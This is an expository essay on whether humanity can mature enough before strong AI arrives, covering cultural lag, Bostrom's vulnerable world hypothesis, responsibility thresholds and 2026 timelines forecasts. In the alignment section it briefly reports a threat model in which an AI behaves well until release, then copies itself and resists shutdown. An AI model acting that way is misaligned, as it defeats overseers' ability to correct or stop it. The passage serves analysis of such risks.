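# Whether humanity can become responsible enough to handle strong AI before it arrives

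## The argument and its origins

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it. For more than a decade, philosophers, physicists and, lately, the heads of some of those companies have asked whether people will be fit to handle it by the time it arrives. Many doubt it, because AI improves quickly while human conduct, law and government change slowly. The worry is older than AI. A sociologist raised it about factories in the 1920s, and physicists raised it about the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

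Whether humanity can become responsible enough in time depends on how far people have to go, how fast they are moving, and when strong AI will arrive. Slow progress might be enough if strong AI is three centuries away, but three years might be too little time even for fast progress.

### Terms

"Strong AI", "advanced AI" and "powerful AI" mean the same thing for most purposes. Philosophers sometimes use "strong AI" for a machine with a conscious mind, but the term doesn't imply consciousness here. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an unusually concrete description in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human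 speed. Such a system would do somewhat more than match people. Superintelligence would go further still, performing far better than the best human experts in virtually every field.

Responsibility here means the ability of those who build, govern and use AI to foresee serious harm, to care about avoiding it, and to act together on that concern. It does not mean blame. A driver who slows before a blind bend because someone may be standing beyond it shows foresight. A driver who slows outside a school, even when late for work and with no police about, shows concern. Joint action is everybody keeping to the same side of the road, which no driver can bring about alone. Having one part does not guarantee the others. A driver may foresee a danger to other people and not care about it, and drivers who do care would still collide if they had no rule about which side to use.

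People can become more responsible in two main ways. Moral change is lasting change in what they value or think right. Institutional change is change in laws, agencies, treaties, company rules and professional norms. Preparation is narrower, and means whatever people do before strong AI arrives to make its arrival safer, such as research, law, testing and agreements between states.

### From cultural lag to the wisdom race

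In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the mismatch "cultural lag". He separated the material side of a society (its machines, factories, buildings and raw materials) from the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to material conditions. The material side usually changes first, and the adjustment sometimes takes decades. In the meantime, people live with rules made for earlier conditions. Americans, for instance, kept felling their forests as if the supply were endless, long after railways and industry had made that assumption unsound. Ogburn judged that a serious conservation policy was due by about the 1870s, but he found little sign of one before 1904.

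Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Machines were killing around 25,000 American workers a year by 1913, and the states had only recently begun to require employers to pay compensation. Germany had run such a scheme since 1884, so ignorance did not explain the delay. Ogburn blamed it on state legislatures that often met only every second year, on people's attachment to old ways they thought right, and on the fact that workers needed the change but society as a whole had to make it. He expected lags to accumulate as invention sped up, but he warned that some are too short to matter and that each needs measuring. Critics thought measurement was the weak point, because someone has to decide when a law ought to have changed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, records that critics faulted the idea for subjectivity and that it briefly revived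 when atomic power arrived. The gap between the speed of technological change and the slower speed of law and oversight is now called the pacing problem.

Ogburn described a society that adapted slowly but meant no great harm and eventually caught up. Bertrand Russell took a much darker view in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), a reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had painted an attractive future built on science. Russell argued that science only helps those in power carry out their purposes more fully. He considered most of those purposes bad, and wrote that "science is no substitute for virtue." He observed that domestic dogs overeat because they descend from wolves that had to be ravenous to survive. People, he thought, have kept an appetite for rivalry in the same way, and industry has removed the old limits on it. Business and propaganda had organised within nations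 but not across them, so each gain in output freed more labour for the contest between states.

Russell then asked whether science might supply the virtue as well. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making army recruits ferocious. Only people who were already kind would use such a substance to make others kind. His one solid hope, which was not a cheerful one, was that a single power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and that its rule would slowly develop into an orderly world government.

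The atomic bomb made the matter urgent. In May 1946 Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 for a campaign to teach the public "a new type of thinking". The power of the atom, he told them, had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (1946), a New York Times report, lists several veterans of the bomb project among those who signed the appeal. Eight months later the target had risen to a million dollars, and Einstein (1947) wrote in a fundraising letter that the thinking to abandon was "narrow nationalisms". He put his faith in informed citizens, though he seems to have recognized the difficulty. When someone at a Princeton meeting in January 1946 asked why minds that could discover the structure of the atom could not devise the political means to control it, Einstein answered that politics is harder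 than physics, according to Grenville Clark's 1955 recollection, quoted on Today in Science History, a website of sourced quotations.

The astronomer Carl Sagan supplied the metaphor that later writers have used most, which is growing up. In the late 1970s, in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he described humanity as passing through a "technological adolescence". He argued that one radio message from another civilisation, even before anyone decoded it, would prove that a species can survive this stage. Nobody has yet received such a message. The metaphor is more hopeful than Russell's picture, since most adolescents grow up, but it assumes that growing up happens by itself if the adolescent lives long enough.

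Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was writing about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of him, quotes his line that, faced with this prospect, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". A longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise adds that superintelligence is a challenge for which people are "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time". The passage continues in an extract quoted in the writer Calum Chace's *Book review superintelligence*, which says that a sensible child would put the bomb down gently and back out of the room. But *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises his closing pages as describing a large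 group of children who all hold triggers, and for whom the right response is a bitter determination to be as competent as they can.

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), Max Tegmark, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People thought of fire extinguishers after inventing fire and seat belts after inventing cars, and wisdom could lag behind because the mistakes were survivable. That approach might no longer work, because with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI a single mistake may be the last, so the wisdom has to come first. Tegmark also offered a reason why it so often does not, which he credited to the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. People get stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the others are doing, but all of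 them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

By 2020 the idea had become central to a general theory of human survival. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote that power had grown enormously while wisdom had grown "only falteringly, if at all", and that humanity lacked the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could not recover. His list nearly matches the three parts of responsibility, with maturity roughly corresponding to concern. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, a short piece for the website Edge, Ord explained that he was moved to study the risks because people alive now could throw away a very long and bright future.

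Amodei's essay takes its title from Sagan. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask the aliens only one question, she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether its "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". He leaves the question open, but says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Unlike Sagan and Ord, he runs a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, so he has some direct influence on the answer.

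### The five premises

The pessimistic argument that these writers suggest, though few of them would sign all of it, has five premises.

1. Handling strong AI well takes more responsibility than humanity now has.
2. Strong AI will come soon.
3. Moral and institutional change on the scale required takes longer than that.
4. Responsibility in some actors does not make up for its lack in others.
5. Neither delay nor help from AI will close the gap in time.

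The conclusion is that humanity will not be responsible enough when strong AI arrives.

A little notation makes the dependence between the premises easier to see. Let *A* be the number of years until strong AI arrives if nobody slows it down, and *M* the number of years people would need, at their present pace, to become responsible enough. If people still have some way to go, *M* is greater than zero. If strong AI comes before they get there, *M* is greater than *A*. Now suppose that deliberate delay adds *d* years to the wait, and that AI itself, by helping people to reason or to negotiate, takes *h* years off the time they need. The conclusion then requires

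*M* − *h* > *A* + *d*, or equivalently *M* − *A* > *d* + *h*.

For the argument to hold, the shortfall has to be larger than people can make up. As a hypothetical example, if maturity takes 40 years and strong AI is 5 years away, the shortfall is 35 years. If people delayed strong AI by 10 years and help from AI saved another 15, they would still be 10 years late. With the same delay, they would be ready on time if AI help saved 25 years.

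The argument assumes that people today are not responsible enough to handle strong AI well. This assumption could be false if existing companies and governments are better than their reputation, or if strong AI turns out to be easy to control and so demands less of them. It also depends on what "well" means, since avoiding extinction is a lower standard than sharing the benefits fairly.

If strong AI is a long way off, the argument is less urgent, but it could still be true, because a change that takes centuries might still come too late. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, rejected the second premise in an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reprints. He thought AI that turned on people might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that working to prevent it now made as much sense as fighting overpopulation on Mars.

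The third premise claims that both people's morals and their laws change slowly, and the argument needs both claims. Luke Muehlhauser argued for a version of this premise in a 2014 essay, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that human moral dispositions suit a much smaller and less dangerous world. But laws might change quickly even if morals do not. Seat-belt laws did not require drivers to become better people first, and if strong AI is like cars in this respect, good rules could arrive in time without much moral change.

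The fourth premise determines whose progress *M* should track. If many people could each trigger a catastrophe, as Bostrom describes, *M* should track the least responsible person who can still do enormous damage, because the good sense of the others gives little protection. If instead a few careful companies and governments could restrain everyone else, the question is only whether those few will be ready. It might then not matter very much if humanity at large remained as immature as Russell feared.

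Both halves of the last premise must hold, and it isn't enough for each to hold separately, because a modest delay and modest help from AI might together close a gap that neither could close alone. Russell's discussion of physiologists contains an early argument for the half about help, which is that people who lack good will are unlikely to use a tool for acquiring it.

Since the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent should give the whole set only about 33 percent. But the premises are not independent. The third premise, that people will be too slow, is more likely to be true if strong AI comes sooner, so evidence for an early arrival strengthens two premises at once. The argument concludes only that people will be unready for strong AI, and they could still avoid harm by luck.

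Many who accept the argument add that politics and propaganda slow preparation further. Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes a subject of political contest. If opinion then divides along party lines, the result is partisan polarisation. Propaganda is organised messaging, true or false, meant to move opinion toward a sponsor's goal. Amodei, for example, holds that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 helped cause a political backlash. In the notation above, the claim is that such contests increase *M* and perhaps reduce *d*, because rival parties or states find it harder to agree on a delay. The conclusion follows from the five premises without this claim. The claim could matter most if people would otherwise have been ready just in time.

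## How much responsibility would be enough

The first premise, that humanity is not yet responsible enough to handle strong AI well, is hard to judge because people mean different things by "well". Some mean only that the machines obey, while others mean that humanity works out what it owes to every being that can suffer.

### Four thresholds

"Enough" responsibility could mean any of four thresholds: alignment, restraint, protection and wisdom. They are listed roughly from least to most demanding, based on how many people have to behave responsibly and how much they have to care about others. The order might be quite different if they were ranked by technical difficulty.

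Researchers and managers at frontier developers have to be responsible enough to achieve alignment, which means building AI that does what its makers intend. Failure would mean an AI system taking control from people. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) explain how this could happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Developers rely on human evaluators to notice bad behaviour and penalise it in training, but this stops working once a system does things the evaluators cannot understand. A system with its own goals might behave well until its makers release it, then copy itself widely before resisting being shut down.

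Restraint means not releasing unsafe AI and not racing to build it. Company heads, investors and the governments of leading states each have to hold back without being sure that the others will. They could fail even if none of them were wicked. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes an example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler was not waiting.

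Protection means stopping people from using AI to cause mass destruction or seize power. Police, courts, armies and legislatures are responsible for it wherever the technology spreads. Failure could mean a man-made pandemic or a coup. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert or refuse to shoot. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army of drones and robots built to obey one person would remove that check. A leading technology company might be able to build such an army itself.

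Wisdom means deciding well about the long-run future, including who gets the resources of space and how people should treat digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Whole societies have to meet this threshold, and one that fails might still look prosperous. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare digital minds to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected for fast growth and which exist in vast numbers with no say in the matter. Companies will have reason to make some AI systems act as if they have feelings, because customers want companions, and to train others to deny having any. Behaviour will therefore be poor evidence of whether an AI system has feelings. People could also be too generous to digital minds. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

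### Whether aligned AI would take care of the rest

On the "all or nothing" view, only alignment really matters. If people fail to align AI, it permanently takes power from them, but if they succeed, they can ask a superintelligence to deal with weapons, dictators and every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this view as common among people who expect superintelligence, and cite essays by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes. If this view is correct, humanity needs only enough responsibility to align AI.

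The view is right about some problems. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than chemists can, a chemist's search by hand today will make little difference once that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and ask when it stops being true. People can leave a problem for later if it will arise only after superintelligence can help and the best ways of dealing with it will still be available then. Early work is also worth doing where it would change how soon that help comes, how good it is, or who gets it.

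Atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that would assemble objects from individual molecules, will probably come late in the period of rapid invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it.

An agreement between the United States and China to share power cannot wait. Write *u*(*x*) for the value that a country puts on controlling a fraction *x* of the world's resources, with *u*(0) = 0. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence would rather have a guaranteed fifth of everything than gamble on all of it if

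*u*(0.2) > 0.2 × *u*(1).

This is true whenever each extra share of resources is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of resources, a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2. The favourite, with an 80 percent chance, would also prefer a guaranteed four fifths, because that is worth 0.89 and the gamble is worth 0.8. Both countries should therefore sign. Once one of them has won, it is choosing between four fifths and everything, and has no selfish reason to share. A superintelligence could then give excellent advice, but it could not restore the uncertainty that made the bargain attractive. The winner might also break an agreement signed earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

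Seizures of power are a more direct problem for the all-or-nothing view. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country, and would then control any later superintelligence. Alignment, in the sense of doing what the makers intend, would help the group keep power. *AI Moral Alignment* quotes Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, as saying that choosing whose values to align a system to may turn out to be harder than the technical problem.

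Some decisions can wait only if people act early to keep them open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. This would allow time for a long reflection, a period of careful deliberation before irreversible choices. Without the agreement, whoever launched first might hold distant star systems indefinitely. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one is nearly 60 years old.

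If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, before strong AI arrives people need only be wise enough to keep open the choices that better-advised people would want to make later. That requires much less than full wisdom, but well more than alignment.

### Vulnerable worlds

How much protection people need depends on how destructive future technology is. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than care. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom argues that if anybody could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, governments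 could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world, and a few people in every large population would have used the bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks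 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Part of Bostrom's analysis bears directly on the first premise, because it considers how much it would help if people became better. It would help very little when a technology puts mass destruction within reach of ordinary individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A made-up example shows why. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, about one in a million, and the number needed to destroy civilisation is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with an equal chance of falling in each tenfold range. The chance that 8,000 are enough is then log 8,000 ÷ log 10,000, or about 98 percent. If moral progress halves their number to 4,000, the chance is still about 90 percent.

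Moral improvement would help much more if the danger came from a few powerful states. An incentive to strike first is far less alarming between two countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden. Bostrom thinks such good relations are hard to bring about, but easier than reforming nearly every potential mass murderer. Moral change in a handful of governments might therefore achieve more than the same change spread across the public.

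Bostrom looks to intensive policing within states and strong governance between them for a general solution. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear while AI monitored them for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The drawbacks, which Bostrom deliberately leaves to others, are considerable. A government that could watch everybody would be as well placed to stop an opposition party as a terrorist, so protection against mass destruction can undermine protection against seizures of power.

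### The supply of safety

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, and thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause great destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he judges, bioengineering had plausibly made smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction at much lower cost. The danger also depends on ideas and institutions, because they influence which technologies people pursue and how well others can defend against them.

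Nielsen does not think alignment can contain the danger, because in his view a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Scientists who learn to control how a virus evades the immune system can use that knowledge to make better gene therapies, but someone could also use it to make a worse disease. His example is Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its makers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model is bad at designing viruses that infect humans. Nielsen considers it nearly certain that further training on the missing viruses would remove this limitation, and gene-therapy companies have a commercial reason to try.

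Nielsen acknowledges that the claim about dual use is a rule of thumb. Whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm overall is an empirical question. Evo 2 is also an easy case for his argument because anyone can download and retrain it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own computers can make tampering much harder. Nielsen answers that armies and other companies will build unrestricted versions, so he regards a powerful and stably aligned AI system as a contradiction in terms.

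He compares alignment to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. Societies have dealt with fire by changing almost everything except the match. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, compliance with fire codes, and systems to detect and respond to fires. According to a history of fire safety by The Roots of Progress, a blog on technological progress, large parts of cities regularly burned down until the end of the nineteenth century, and the improvement came from many measures working together. The neighbours of a tenant who falls asleep with a lit cigarette are much safer today than they would have been in 1850, even though the tenant is no more responsible.

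Nielsen calls the amount of such protection that a society produces its "supply of safety", and he wants to raise it. Markets supply plenty of safety when customers see the harm quickly. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets supply too little when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Markets will provide much alignment work, because customers want AI that does what they ask. But Nielsen expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to be slow to appear and hard to blame on any one company, so the money for protection will have to come from outside the market. He also thinks that no generation can finish the job, because each powerful new technology raises the problem again.

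The fire code shows that rules and materials can protect careless people from themselves and from each other. But people had to write the code, enforce it and pay for it, so it moved the need for responsibility from millions of tenants to far fewer officials and builders. They also had centuries of fires to learn from, whereas Tegmark worried that the first disaster with strong AI might leave no chance to learn from it.

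### The case for ordinary prudence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will manage AI much as they managed electricity and the internet, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. In slides from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

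In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) sets out what he considers the best sceptical reply to his own position. The reply is that people have usually allowed innovation and fixed problems as they appeared. For every case like asbestos, there are thousands in which existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and monitor suspicious groups, and AI will help them. Nielsen adds that anyone told in 5000 BC that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin. Instead, the results included the rule of law and the separation of powers.

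All of this requires institutions to improve quickly enough, though it doesn't require people to become morally mature. Nielsen disagrees about whether institutions can improve that quickly. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If an expert can be that wrong about a nearly finished weapon, institutions may have little time to adjust after the surprise.

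In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it under control without aligning it. But in a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AI arrives. Both would therefore predict good experience with weaker systems, so such experience does little to show which camp is right.

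Prudence and sound engineering are most convincing as safeguards against accidents and small-time criminals. They are less convincing when the head of the government that writes the safety rules is the one misusing AI. Engineering, however good, also cannot determine what people owe to a digital mind.

### Counting other beings

Some writers set a higher standard. In *Developing AI Safety*, Ronen Bar (2025) describes a "power-ethics gap": humanity's power is growing fast, while its ethical progress has been much slower, if there has been any. Bar, a former investigative journalist who has worked undercover in slaughterhouses, counts the suffering of animals as well as people. Bar thinks the evidence suggests that probably all vertebrates, and possibly many invertebrates, are sentient, meaning that they can feel. Bar therefore distinguishes between people losing control of AI and people keeping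 control but using it to do terrible things to other beings. For example, an AI system that faithfully carried out people's present wishes might run slaughterhouses more efficiently.

By this standard the first premise is easy to defend, since people have almost complete power over farm animals and have used it to build factory farms. Not everyone will accept the standard, because sentience alone does not determine how much an animal's interests should weigh against a person's, and someone who gives them little weight will see a much smaller gap. But the treatment of animals is still evidence of how people might treat digital minds, which will also be unlike people, useful to them and unable to vote.

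The people in this debate are mostly measuring humanity against different thresholds. Those who hold the all-or-nothing view want alignment and enough restraint to achieve it, and if they are right, a fairly small number of competent people could be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want protection, and expect AI to develop slowly enough for familiar institutions to provide it. Bostrom and Nielsen also want protection, but against technology that may be far more destructive than those institutions can handle. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) ask for enough stability between rival powers to build a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, which takes both restraint and protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse want enough wisdom in advance to keep the most important choices open, and would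 leave many of those choices until later. Bar asks for full wisdom, for the sake of animals and digital minds as well as people.

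## How much time there is

People have to meet any of these standards before strong AI arrives, and in 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates much earlier. In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The most-cited researchers who replied gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of this.

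### Forecasts at the end of 2026

One of the shortest forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project published on November 10, 2026. It covers two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is somewhat more than strong AI requires. All the authors think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are in effect estimates of *A*, the wait for strong AI if nobody delays it. On these numbers, *A* could easily be little more than a year.

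The forecasters' main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI assistance explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. The forecasters had not expected this so soon. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

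They then projected the trend forward by several methods, which put the superhuman AI researcher somewhere between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Some start from METR's estimate, and others rely on Anthropic's own figures for automation or on people's reports of their own productivity. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

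The group's record is a reason for caution about exact dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts barely changed in August, but then the METR study brought them forward sharply. They could move back just as fast if the study turns out to be wrong.

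OpenAI's measurements also show fast progress, with much left to do. The company estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, completed without human intervention 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the gain may come from people learning which jobs to hand over. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

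In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also conceded that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, above the earlier trend. It also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months, which could allow the trend to continue. But high benchmark scores don't establish that AI can do a job. When Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short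 articles, it concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation.

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, AI's progress in mathematics had changed his mind, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. In three years AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which training recipe works best and can find out by testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, discusses the forecast of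 Christiano, an alignment researcher, who sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He mainly doubts the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ever better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. Each improvement speeds up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, because he thinks there is too little evidence for a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two still agreed on more than their host had expected. Both think even Erdil's figure is high enough that the world needs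 a serious plan. If full automation includes physical work, Erdil's date for strong AI may be earlier than 2040.

Even 2040 is ten years sooner than the earlier survey's date of 2050, so the second premise, that strong AI will come soon, looks fairly well supported. Still, waiting one year calls for different plans than waiting fourteen. If people needed 40 years to become responsible enough, they would be late either way. The difference matters much more for work that takes a few years, such as writing a law, negotiating a treaty or building a laboratory to test AI systems.

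### Arrival as a span

These forecasts give dates, but strong AI will probably arrive piece by piece. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that if AI progress keeps accelerating, people should expect a series of transformative changes rather than one big step. AI can already prove theorems that leading mathematicians could not, yet it fails at ordinary office tasks. Later changes could include AI that replaces a company's programmers, AI that runs the research that produces better AI, AI that beats experts at nearly everything, and finally the spread of such AI through the economy.

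The crucial moment for alignment is probably when AI takes over AI research. From then on, each generation of AI would build the next, and people would find it harder to check the work. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the system itself. Alignment and computer security therefore have to be ready before strong AI arrives, and *A* overstates the time available for both.

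Other preparations have different deadlines. Protection against engineered diseases could be needed even earlier, because AI would only need to be good at biology to help a murderer create such a disease. Rules for AI in schools can wait until schools use it widely.

People may also disagree about whether AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic calculated that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The Rundown AI notes that the calculation relied partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI counts how many delegated tasks its agents complete. A government that wanted to act when AI took over most AI research would first have to choose a measure.

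### When technology speeds up and people do not

Once AI does much of the world's research, far more could change in a year than does now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI researchers that companies could run might grow 25-fold a year, because the chips available for running AI grow about 2.5-fold and efficiency about tenfold. If AI did as much research as all human researchers this year and the trend held, it would do 25 times as much next year, and total research would grow about 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

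Progress can lag behind total effort, though, because a drug trial still takes time however many researchers analyse the results, and discoveries may become harder to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or medicine. Limits on chip production, electricity and data could also stop the trend.

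"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster change would affect decisions by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which took 13 days, lasts about 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

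The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not. If everything sped up equally, including the people making decisions, the same events would simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the asymmetric case to living through the century's technological change at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

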